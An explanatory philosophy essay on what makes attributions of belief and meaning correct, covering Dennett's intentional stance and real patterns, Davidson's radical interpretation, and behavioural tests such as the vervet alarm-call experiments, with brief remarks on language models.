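# Attributing beliefs and meanings to a system: interpretive and normative accounts, and whether behaviour can test them

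## What does it mean to attribute a belief or a meaning to a system?

To attribute a belief to a person, an animal or a machine is to claim that it takes something to be true. To attribute a meaning is to claim that it uses a word or a sentence to say one thing rather than another. People routinely use such claims to explain what others have done and to predict what they will do next. Philosophers disagree about what makes the claims correct. Some look for a state inside the believer. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis looked to the interpretation that makes best sense of the believer's behaviour, while Robert Brandom and Allan Gibbard treat claims about belief and meaning as partly claims about what someone ought to do or accept. The dispute matters because behaviour is often the only evidence an observer has.

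"System" is a neutral word for anything to which someone attributes a belief or a meaning. It covers chatbots, which a growing number of users describe in terms they once kept for people and animals, as Shevlin observes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). The philosophical question is about literal attributions, which Shevlin distinguishes from "ironic" ones, such as a reader's remark that a character in a novel is jealous.

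### One umbrella, several explanations

Ruth takes an umbrella as she leaves for work. Different combinations of beliefs and desires explain this equally well. The obvious one is that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. This explanation also needs a belief that usually goes unstated, that umbrellas keep off water. But Ruth may instead expect a cloudless day and want shade. She may have borrowed the umbrella from a colleague and want to return it, or she may think it looks smart and have no view about the weather.

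The belief doesn't determine the act either. If Ruth is certain it will rain but likes getting wet, she won't take the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses a case of this kind against older theories that tried to define each belief by outward behaviour. Defining "believes that it will rain" as "tends to take an umbrella" gives the wrong result for people who enjoy the rain. Adding "if she wants to stay dry and thinks that umbrellas help" brings a desire and another belief into the definition, and these are the sort of thing it was meant to explain.

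Ruth could also have two of these reasons at once, if she expects rain and owes her colleague the umbrella. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to act. On this view, the question of which reason she acted on has a definite meaning, but just watching her pick up the umbrella doesn't answer it.

### Content and attitude

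"Ruth believes that it will rain" names a subject (Ruth), an attitude (belief) and a content, which is what she believes (that it will rain). Philosophers call belief, desire, hope and fear propositional attitudes, since each is an attitude towards a proposition. A proposition is what "It will rain" and its German translation both express. People can have different attitudes towards the same content. Mellor's *Computational Psychology* (1984) lists desiring, fearing, hoping and being glad that it is raining. Mellor adds that a belief can affect what someone does without coming to mind. He opens a tap because he believes that water flows only through open taps, though he hardly ever thinks about it. Attributing a belief to someone therefore does not mean reporting what they are thinking at the time.

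The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that mental phenomena differ from physical ones in having an object that need not exist. In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm restated this thesis as three marks of the sentences we use to describe minds. First, the object mentioned need not exist. Diogenes can look for an honest man even if there are none, but he cannot sit in a tub unless there is a tub. Second, a sentence about what someone believes need not imply that the belief is true or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" can be true whether or not there are any. Third, two names for the same person are not always interchangeable. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, and Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but it does not follow that they knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

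The last of these marks is hard for an observer to detect. Suppose the colleague who lent the umbrella also runs the chess club, and Ruth does not know this. She wants to return the umbrella to her colleague, but it would be wrong to say that she wants to return it to the head of the chess club. Her walk to the colleague's desk looks the same under both descriptions. Only further behaviour, such as her answer when asked who runs the chess club, shows which description is right.

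### Why belief, desire and meaning come together

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, in definitions that Goldstein and Levinstein quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Someone desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would help make P true, supposing her beliefs are true. She believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would help satisfy her desires, supposing P and her other beliefs are true. An act is therefore evidence for a belief and a desire together. For example, an interpreter who attributes to Ruth a desire for shade will also attribute to her a belief that it is sunny.

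If Ruth is asked what she believes and answers "It's going to pour", her answer helps only an interpreter who knows what her words mean. Chisholm shows why that knowledge is hard to get from behaviour alone. He criticises Rudolf Carnap's proposal that the meaning of a word for a speaker is, roughly, the condition an object must satisfy before the speaker is willing to apply the word to it. Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog and says yes to the question "Hund?". By Carnap's definition, the fox satisfies the condition, so Karl's word for dogs applies to at least one fox. Counting only what Karl does more often than not fails too. If he has met only one fox and mistook it for a dog, the definition implies that his word "Fuchs" does not apply to that fox. The natural repair is to speak of the condition that Karl must *believe* an object to satisfy. But this makes meaning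 depend on belief, so one cannot then define belief by the use of words. Chisholm reports that Carnap later conceded that a definition of "designates" should make use of "believes".

Davidson found the same circle in interpretation. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter has to know what a speaker believes to find out what a sentence means, and has to know what the sentence means to find out what the speaker believes. Davidson thought an interpreter could start by holding one of the two fixed while working out the other. Desire is part of the circle too, because Ruth might say it is pouring only to get rid of a guest.

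Some philosophers deny that the dependence goes this deep. *Three Views of Language* describes, and argues against, a "mentalist" picture on which facts about what people think are more basic than facts about any public language, and rest on the contents of representations in each thinker's private code. A mentalist can accept that the observer faces a circle and still hold that the facts about thought come first. The circle would then make it hard to find out what someone believes and means, but would give no reason to think that belief and meaning are the same kind of thing.

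### Three answers to what makes an attribution right

Representationalists hold that Ruth believes that it will rain if she has an inner state that has this content and plays the right causal role. She can use it in inference, and together with her wish to stay dry, it causes her to reach for an umbrella. Jerry Fodor took such states to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". Fred Dretske explained a state's content by its function. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, steer them down and away from oxygen-rich water, so the magnets can be said to represent the direction of safety. Dretske thought that belief requires a much richer set of such systems, acquired partly through learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representational picture.

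Interpretivists (also called interpretationists) hold that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, by some stated standard of interpretation. Dennett's standard is success in predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy he called the intentional stance. Davidson's is success in making sense of what a creature says and does, taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts interpretivism with representationalism using an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic activist. For an interpretivist, Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is inside his head. A representationalist may well infer from his conduct that he has the right inner states, but would have to withdraw the attribution if he turned out to lack them. Dispositionalists hold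 a view similar to interpretivism, but they identify the belief with the pattern of what Rudolfo does and would do, and say less about interpreters.

On normative accounts, an attribution places the believer under some standard. For Brandom, to believe that it will rain is to have undertaken a commitment that one is answerable for and that other speakers keep track of. Gibbard explains claims about meaning through the plans they express for what to accept in various situations. The shared idea, in the words of *The Normativity of Meaning*, is that meaning is linked "not only to what we do, but also to what we ought ...". Weaker versions add only one necessary condition, that a state must be defective when false to be a belief, and leave the rest of the theory open. Many representationalists accept that condition, so the three families partly overlap.

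### Two ways for norms to enter

An interpreter may use a norm to choose an attribution. When Ruth looks out at the rain and reaches for the umbrella, we conclude that she believes it is raining, because we assume that people are mostly right about what is in front of them and mostly reasonable in what they do about it. Without that assumption, we could instead explain her action by saying she believes that the sun is out and that umbrellas improve a tan. Philosophers call this principle charity. The attribution it selects, that Ruth believes it is raining, can still be a description with no "ought" in it. Some philosophers deny that charity is a norm at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) reports their argument that Davidson's principle determines what it is to be a belief or a meaningful utterance, and so doesn't tell anyone what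 to do.

A much stronger thesis is that attributing a belief or meaning to a system is itself a claim about what the system ought to do. Paul Boghossian gave the best-known argument for it. If someone means green by "green", it is correct for her to apply the word to green things and incorrect to apply it to others. Boghossian argued that this immediately implies how she ought to use the word. His opponents agree that meaning determines which uses are correct, but deny that this implies anything about what she ought to do. They reply that a speaker who calls a red thing green has said something false, but that classifying statements as true or false does not by itself tell anyone what to say.

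The difference between functionalist and normative accounts matters for testing when someone fails to draw a conclusion that follows from their beliefs. Suppose we attribute two beliefs to Ruth, that it will rain and that if it rains the match will be off. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, hold that these beliefs *typically cause* the belief that the match will be off. Nick Zangwill holds that anyone who has them *ought* to believe it. If Ruth keeps packing her boots for the match, the functionalist has some evidence that she lacks one of the two beliefs. On Zangwill's view, she may have both and be making a mistake.

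Those who think that attributing a meaning or belief involves an "ought" also disagree about whether norms or content come first. Brandom holds that norms give words and beliefs their content. Others hold only that content, whatever its source, gives rise to norms. Gibbard fits neither description well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, he thinks the concept of meaning is normative but the property of meaning is not.

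### What counts as behaviour

In the narrowest sense, behaviour is the movements a system actually makes and the sentences it actually produces. This is too little evidence for attributing beliefs, since many beliefs never show in it. The encyclopedia's entry on belief mentions an American who rarely leaves home and believes that there is at least one church in Nice, and a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. Most theorists therefore also count dispositions, which are what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. Salt is soluble even when it is dry. In the same way, Ruth may be disposed to say yes if asked whether it will rain, to show surprise if the sky stays clear and to plan her day around a wet afternoon. Some dispositionalists also include private episodes, such as feeling surprise or saying something silently to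 oneself. An outside observer cannot check these, and interpretivists leave them out.

An experiment creates the circumstances in which a disposition produces output. Suppose a friend offers Ruth a raincoat at the door. She may well leave the umbrella behind if she only wanted to keep dry, but she will still take it if she meant to return it. One trial gives one response, while a disposition covers indefinitely many, so the experimenter always has to infer the disposition from the trial. An experimenter can ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the same question in slightly different words, and the answers may change a good deal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that such models have beliefs and desires. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, but that is a different kind of evidence and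 does not count as "behaviour" here.

### Three questions of testing

Three different things might be at stake when someone asks whether behaviour can test an attribution.

1. Can behaviour refute an attribution? Ruth strolls through a downpour with the umbrella closed in her hand, which seems to refute the claim that she wants to stay dry and believes it is raining.
2. Can behaviour decide between rival attributions? Ruth accepts the raincoat and leaves the umbrella at home, which favours "she expects rain" over "she is returning a loan".
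3. Can behaviour decide between theories of attribution? An interpretivist and a representationalist agree about everything Rudolfo does and would do, and disagree about what would make it true that he believes anything.

A refutation of the first sort shows only that something in a combination of attributed beliefs and desires is wrong. After Ruth's stroll, an interpreter can still attribute the belief about rain to her by dropping the claim that she wants to stay dry.

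When no behaviour favours one attribution over a rival, the choice between them may be underdetermined, meaning that one may be right but the available evidence does not settle which. It may instead be indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes one right and the other wrong. Dennett and Davidson both accepted indeterminacy for at least some cases.

It is harder to test which theory is right, because the theories disagree about which evidence counts. Goldstein and Levinstein face this problem with language models. On the interpretivist account, they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals, and find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. On the representationalist account, they also ask what the model's internal states represent and how those states guide its output. They expect faster progress on these questions because researchers can inspect all of a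 model's workings. A discovery about those workings could lead a representationalist to withdraw an attribution that an interpretivist would have no reason to give up, because the model's behaviour would be the same.

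## How does Dennett's intentional stance decide what a system believes?

An interpretivist has to say which interpretation of a system is correct, and Dennett picks the one that predicts best. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) starts from two views of belief that people tend to treat as the only options. On the first, whether a man believes there is milk in the fridge is like whether he has a certain virus. The answer lies inside him, and outsiders can only make good guesses. On the second, it is more like whether he has style or talent, which depends a lot on who is asking and why. Dennett draws on both views. He holds that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, but that an observer can discern it only by adopting a particular predictive strategy, and can confirm it only by seeing how well that strategy works.

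### Three ways to predict a chess computer

One way to predict what a chess computer will do next is to find out what it is made of and what forces act on it, then apply the laws of physics. This method, called the physical stance, always works in principle but is hopeless in practice for a computer, though a cook uses a modest version of it to predict what happens to a pot left on the burner too long.

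Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will behave according to its design. Anyone who knows the program can work out the next move, and almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is broken or filled with liquid helium, the method fails and the predictor has to return to physics. Dennett uses the design stance for kidneys and stamens as well as for clocks, which raises the question of whether it needs a designer. Vermaas (2010) and his co-authors find two versions of it in Dennett's work, one that doesn't refer to a designer and one that does, and that therefore already involves taking the intentional stance towards the designer.

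A human opponent normally takes the intentional stance instead of using either method. She treats the computer as a player that knows the position and wants to win, so she expects it to make a good move. For example, she reasons that it won't take her knight because it knows that doing so would lose its rook. She often can't predict the exact move this way, but she can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen with some merit.

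### From a situation to beliefs and desires

The strategy runs in a fixed order. Here it is applied to Ruth, who is standing at her window before work while it rains.

1. Treat her as a rational agent.
2. Work out what she ought to believe, given where she is and what she is up to. She can see the street, so she believes that it is raining.
3. Work out what she ought to want. She wants to arrive at work dry.
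4. Predict that she will do what furthers her desires if her beliefs are true. She will take the umbrella.

The second and third steps require the most work, and Dennett gives rules for both. The rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience so far has made available. Under this rule, Ruth will know that the street is wet but not the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers on the pavement, which she could easily find out but has no interest in. People apply this rule strictly. If a man watched someone load a gun and later says he didn't know it was loaded, hardly anyone will believe him without an extraordinary story. Dennett admits that the rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, since people forget even important things.

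Dennett's rule also leaves out false beliefs, which need a separate explanation of how they arose. For example, a man in a bar might falsely believe that there is a snake on the next stool. To make sense of this, an interpreter credits him with many true beliefs: that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, that he seems to see a snake on it. Only his belief that the snake is there is mistaken, because of a hallucination or a trick of the light. Dennett concludes that any believer has mostly true beliefs, and guesses that his rule covers more than nine-tenths of what a person believes.

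To attribute desires, the interpreter starts with a few that need no further explanation, such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and adds whatever the system takes to be a means to those ends. Language allows much more specific desires. No one could tell from a diner's silent behaviour that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy. But Dennett thinks speech also makes desires and beliefs look more exact than they were. He imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who replies "How many?" People often have to be this precise in everyday conversation, and philosophers who look only at their answers may come to think of beliefs as sentences stored in the head.

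The interpreter also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. The interpreter then lowers this standard where the evidence requires it. Real people fall far short of this ideal, and critics have objected to the whole method on that ground. Dennett replies in *True Believers* that the strategy needs the system to be only rational enough to draw the conclusions that matter to what it is doing at the moment. As with charity, the "ought" in these rules guides the choice of an attribution and is not part of the attribution itself.

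### Why a lectern is not a believer

The strategy works on many things besides people. Hunters use it to design traps. A clam that "believes" danger is near keeps its shell shut until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed. A thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second best.

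Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance seems to give beliefs to everything, even the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, a rational lectern would stay put, and it does. A correct prediction would then be enough to show that it has beliefs. Dennett answers that the strategy gave him no new predictive power here, because he already knew the lectern would do nothing and invented a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

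The intentional stance may be practical for one observer and unnecessary for another. An engineer can predict a thermostat without talking about beliefs, and Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so clever that they can predict human beings in the same way, particle by particle. If having beliefs depended on an observer's need for the stance, we would be believers for one another but not for the Martians. Dennett finds this intolerable, but thinks it doesn't follow from his view, because observers can choose whether to take the stance but not whether it would succeed.

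Dennett also argues that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, yet fail to notice that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In a second example, a Martian competing with a human overhears the same telephone call, in which Mrs Gardner tells her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on his way home with the boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

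For Dennett, to have beliefs, or be a "true believer", is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. To believe that it will rain is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a stricter condition, on which talk of beliefs is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. Ruth easily meets it, since she might take an umbrella, order a taxi or cancel a picnic, and these movements have very little in common physically.

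### A pattern is real if it shortens the description

The reply to Nozick depends on there being something in human behaviour for the Martians to miss. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tries to say exactly what that is, using six small images, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, but it got some dots wrong at random. In the version of the essay in Bedau and Humphreys's collection, the share of noise is 25% in image A, 10% in B, 25% in C, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F. The bars are plain in D and blurred in E. No one can see them in F, because an image with half of its dots wrong is just noise.

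Dennett uses a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin to say when the bars are "really there". Listing every dot in one of the images as black or white takes 900 bits. An image is random if no exact description of it is shorter than that list, and otherwise it contains a pattern. D contains a pattern because giving the rule for the bars and listing the few dots that break it takes fewer than 900 bits.

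Identifying each wrong dot among 900 takes ten bits. For the noisier images, the list of wrong dots soon becomes longer than the full list, so a more compact code is needed. Claude Shannon's formula gives the lowest average number of bits per dot that any code can achieve when a share *p* of the dots is wrong: −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

| Image | Wrong dots (about) | Bits to name each wrong dot | Bits with the best code |
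|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| B | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

The rule for the bars adds a few bits to each total. By this standard the pattern is real in A to E, though it shortens the description less as the noise grows, and in F it doesn't shorten it at all.

A pattern exists even if no one has found the shorter description. If the dots of image B were turned into a string of digits and letters, the bars would still be there, although no human reader would notice them. Calling the image "F" and sending that single letter doesn't count as a shorter description, because a system with a name for every possible image of 900 dots needs names that are 900 bits long.

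Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to explain how we attribute beliefs. The game is a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. This rule alone determines what happens, so anyone can use it to predict the next state without error. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy them. In principle, one could build a computer from such parts, using something like ten trillion cells, and have it play chess against itself. An observer who knew only the rule could predict what the computer would do by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who guessed that the cells were playing chess could instead predict White's next move by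 working out its best one. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks that we save about as much when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him.

### Two observers and one set of data

A shorter description may contain some errors, and people can reasonably disagree about how many to accept. Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones sees a simple pattern of bars, treats everything else as noise and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is the real one. Jones replies that he does far less work per bet, makes more bets and is getting just as rich. Dennett sides with neither, because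 he thinks both patterns are in the data. Which one to use depends on how much errors matter and how much effort the observer can spare.

He then has them interpret a person, Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, but where they differ, they sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown may expect her to kill herself when Jones does not. If she does, that would seem to favour Brown's account, but Jones has been right on other occasions, such as when Ella ordered the lobster and Brown had expected the steak, and both had allowed for some failures from the start. If their successes even out, and neither can improve his account by studying its failures, Dennett holds that no further fact makes one of them right about what Ella believes.

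One failed prediction of behaviour can't refute an attribution, since every interpreter expects some failures. Dennett still thinks that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, and that the sign is a growing number of excuses needed to save it. Someone who insists that Ella didn't know the gun was loaded may have to add that she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, and then explain why she would think that. An account that needs a new exception for every event is no longer shorter than a list of the events, so it fails the standard applied to the dots.

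### The coin machine in Panama

A prediction based on a belief can succeed without settling what the belief is about. Dennett allows that a thermostat might have half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same device, wired differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. It could be given an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and its states would become more definitely about the temperature of a room. Dennett sees no point in this series of additions at which real belief begins.

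Another of Dennett's examples is the "two-bitser", a simple coin detector in a US drinks machine ("two bits" is American slang for a quarter). The detector goes into a state, Q, when it accepts a coin, and we might say that Q means "this is a US quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts it into Q, and we call this a mistake. Nothing in the detector makes it a mistake, because the detector responds physically to the disc just as it does to a quarter. It counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-discs, only because people built and installed it to detect quarters.

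Someone then ships the detector to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters, so ordinary vending machines can't tell them apart. Dennett says that if a Panamanian drinks company chose the detector because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q means "this is a quarter-balboa" from the first coin on, and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake. If the detector arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing in particular until somebody puts the detector to use.

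An experimenter who fed coins to the detector in a laboratory would get the same results before and after the journey. To know what state Q means, she would have to ask where the detector works and why it is there. A system's behaviour alone therefore does not determine the content of its states, even on Dennett's view that belief is a matter of predictable behaviour.

Few people object to this account of a coin detector, because its meanings clearly come from its users. The dispute starts when Dennett applies the same rules to people. Suppose someone moves Jones, without his knowledge, to a planet that has "schmorses" instead of horses, and only a trained biologist could tell the two apart. When he looks at a schmorse through a window, does he wrongly believe that he sees a horse, or rightly believe that he sees a schmorse? Dennett says that Fodor, Dretske, John Searle, Tyler Burge and Saul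 Kripke all think there is a fact about this, however hard it may be to find out. They hold that human minds have "original" intentionality, meaning that their states are about things and that this does not derive from anyone's purposes. Dennett thinks the question about Jones is like the one about the coin detector, and may have no answer beyond what is useful to say.

Dennett argues from another science-fiction example. Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until then. To protect the capsule, you build a robot around it, which must find its own energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans while you're unconscious. However clever the robot becomes, its purposes come from yours. Dennett adds that natural selection likewise built human bodies and brains because they helped genes to survive, so if the robot's states have only derived meaning, ours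 do too. A defender of original intentionality can reverse the argument and say that if we are like the robot, and our beliefs clearly have content of their own, then perhaps the robot's do too.

### Orders of intentionality and the vervet monkeys

Biologists have applied the intentional stance to wild animals, where two interpretations can lead to different predictions that they can test by observation. Vervet monkeys in Kenya's Amboseli National Park give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When one monkey gives the leopard call, the others run into the trees. This alone doesn't show that the call carries the information that a leopard is near, since the others may have seen the leopard themselves or noticed what the caller was doing.

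In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported an experiment in which they played recordings of the three calls from a loudspeaker hidden near the monkeys, when no predator was around, and filmed the responses. On hearing leopard calls, monkeys on the ground ran into trees. They looked up for eagle calls and down for snake calls. The three responses remained distinct when the researchers varied the length and loudness of the recordings, which counts against the idea that the calls express only more or less fear. Infants gave the eagle call for many kinds of bird, while adults gave it mainly for the eagles that hunt them.

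The experiment shows that hearers treat the calls differently. It doesn't show what a caller is trying to do, if anything. In 1983 Dennett proposed to sort the possibilities by order of intentionality. A first-order system has beliefs and desires about the world, but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs or desires about mental states, its own or another's, and each further order adds a layer. Suppose that a vervet called Tom gives the leopard call and another, Sam, hears it. The rival accounts of Tom are roughly these:

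- **Zero order:** leopards make Tom anxious in a particular way, and this anxiety makes him produce this cry.
- **First order:** Tom wants Sam to run into the trees.
- **Second order:** Tom wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard.
- **Third order:** Tom wants Sam to believe that Tom wants him to run into the trees.
- **Fourth order:** Tom wants Sam to recognise that Tom wants him to believe that there is a leopard.

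Dennett advised treating the higher accounts as serious hypotheses, working out what each predicts, and setting up situations in which the predictions differ. If the cry is just an effect of anxiety, Tom should also give it when he is alone. If he wants to make Sam run, his crying should depend on whether Sam is there. If he wants to change what Sam believes, it should depend on whether Sam already knows.

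Later work tested the last two predictions. Cheney and Seyfarth found that captive vervets do call differently depending on who is present. Females called more when they were with their own young than with unrelated juveniles. But wild vervets often go on calling long after the whole group has seen the predator. In 1990 they reported an experiment in which captive macaque mothers saw food or a threatening person that their offspring either could or could not see. The mothers called no more when their young were ignorant. These results fit the first-order account better than the second-order one. They don't strictly refute the second-order account, since a mother might know that her offspring is ignorant and not care, but that reading requires attributing to her a surprising indifference to her own young.

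In Uganda, Catherine Crockford and colleagues (2012) placed model vipers in the path of wild chimpanzees. A chimpanzee who saw the snake was more likely to give alarm calls when others nearby had not seen it or heard earlier calls. In a study published in 2017, the group first played the call of another chimpanzee, either an alarm or a call made while resting. Chimpanzees who then found the snake called more after the resting call, as one would expect if they took the other animal to be unaware of the danger. A sceptic can still suggest a rule about behaviour, such as "keep calling until you hear an alarm from the others", which predicts much the same thing without referring to anyone's beliefs. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where what others know and what they have been heard to do lead to different predictions.

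Even if such experiments worked perfectly, they could not decide between some attributions. The same call could mean "There is a leopard" or "Get into the trees", and if vervets always climb when they hear of a leopard, playing the call back to them cannot show which. The only test of an interpretation under the intentional stance is how well it predicts behaviour, and these two predict equally well.

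### Is a useful attribution a true one?

Many of Dennett's critics accept that the intentional stance is useful but deny that this shows anyone has beliefs, because a false theory can be useful. Engineers still calculate with Newton's mechanics, for example, although Einstein's replaced it. Dennett cites the same practice to defend simple patterns that contain errors. A harsher version of the charge, which he associates with Richard Rorty, is that the success of belief-talk may consist only in its users encouraging one another.

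Dennett has a good answer to the harsher version of the objection. Astrology also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but while people have got rich by selling those patterns to others, no one has done so by betting on them. Belief-talk succeeds whether or not people enjoy it. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart of Maine than with a road map of Kansas, and the obvious explanation is that the chart gets the coast right.

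The milder charge is harder to dismiss. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a point, not a piece of matter, and nobody expects to find one by cutting an object open. Yet physicists use such points to state truths about real forces. The comparison has not persuaded everyone. One critic told Dennett that centres of gravity are useful fictions, while Dretske told him they are perfectly real. Dennett also declines to say whether his own view is a kind of realism.

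Fodor thought that talk of beliefs could work so well only if the brain contained a matching pattern, with a structure for each belief. On his view, what we see in behaviour is this inner pattern blurred by noise. The striped images were made that way. Dennett replies with another set, which he made in reverse. He scattered dots more thickly around five positions, then repeatedly sharpened the contrast until bars appeared. The same short description fits these images, although no program contained a rule about bars ten dots wide. Dennett agrees that the brain might contain sentence-like structures, but he argues that the success of the intentional stance does not depend on them, so failing to find them would not show that people have no beliefs. This lack of any requirement about inner structure also causes trouble for the theory, because a machine that gives sensible replies by looking them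 up in an enormous table could show the same pattern in its behaviour.

Others have tried to make the standard stricter without looking for sentences in the head. Millhouse (2021) proposes that when a physical system really has a given pattern, a short computer program can interpret the system as having it. This would count against attributing ambitions to the lectern, and against any reading that works only because the interpreter has built the answers into it. McAllister finds two criteria in Dennett's essay, economy of description and projectability, which means that the pattern continues into new cases. Projectability matters a great deal for beliefs, because an interpreter can always find a compact story about what Ruth has done so far, and the test is whether that story also fits what she does next.

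A different reply questions the contrast between useful and true. Quill Kukla, in "Embodied Stances" (2018), treats a stance as a way of using one's body and skills to cope with things, not only as a method for making predictions. Taking the intentional stance towards Ruth includes looking her in the eye, arguing with her and expecting an answer. For Kukla, what we deal with in this way is real because it can resist us and show that we were wrong. Kukla denies that there is a further, neutral stance from which to ask whether beliefs "literally" exist. Rouse agrees in *Stance and Being* (2020), but argues that people can still compare and judge stances. He also thinks that a stance involves more than a flexible set of bodily positions, and that Kukla and Dennett differ more over what is real than their shared vocabulary suggests.

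Kukla's reading also partly answers Brandom's complaint that only a creature that already has beliefs can adopt a stance, because on this reading the stance starts with practical skill. But it makes the stance harder to test. Jones and Brown can add up their winnings, and Seyfarth and his colleagues could count how many monkeys looked up, but no one has an equally clear way to score how well a person copes with Ruth.

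## How do Davidson and Lewis get from behaviour to beliefs, desires and meanings?

Dennett's rules would let an observer interpret Ruth without hearing her speak. Davidson thought such an observer would miss most of what people believe. People reveal attitudes as exact as the diner's desire for a two-egg omelette only in speech, so an interpreter needs their words and must find out what the words mean. Davidson and Lewis each described a way to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together, without knowing any of them at the start.

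### From "Es regnet" to a theory of German

Davidson presented his first method in his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation". He imagined an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know, with no dictionary or translator. His teacher W. V. Quine had already imagined a translator in this position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports Quine's conclusion that watching the speakers and their surroundings can never yield a uniquely correct translation. Davidson's interpreter builds a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true, instead of a translation manual. A manual pairs the sentences of one language with those of another, and someone could memorise the pairs without understanding either language.

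She can't begin with detailed knowledge of what the speakers believe or intend, as Davidson's *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) stresses. She begins instead with a simpler attitude, that of holding a sentence true. Amoretti and colleagues explain why Davidson allows himself this evidence: the interpreter can know that Kurt holds a sentence true without knowing which truth he takes it to express. For instance, he may nod whenever she repeats the sounds "Es regnet". Her reasoning then runs like this:

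1. Kurt, a German speaker, holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near Kurt at noon on Saturday.
2. After many such observations, she generalises: German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near them, and not otherwise.
3. She concludes that "Es regnet", spoken by someone at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time.

Between the second line and the third, the interpreter moves from what speakers hold true to what is true, and the principle of charity justifies this step. Kurt will sometimes mistake a garden sprinkler for rain, so the generalisation has exceptions, and she looks for the theory that fits best overall.

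Speakers can always build new sentences, so the interpreter can't list a truth condition for each one. Davidson's theory is instead a finite set of rules from which a truth condition follows for every sentence, on a model that the logician Alfred Tarski devised for formal languages. One rule might be that a sentence with "und" between two others is true if both of them are. With that rule and the conditions for "Es regnet" and "Es schneit" (it is snowing), the interpreter covers infinitely many sentences. She first looks for words like "und" by finding patterns in what people accept. For example, people who accept "A und B" also accept A and accept B. She then turns to sentences that people accept at some times and reject at others, such as "Es regnet". She ends with sentences like "Schnee ist weiss" (snow is white), which people accept whatever is going on around them.

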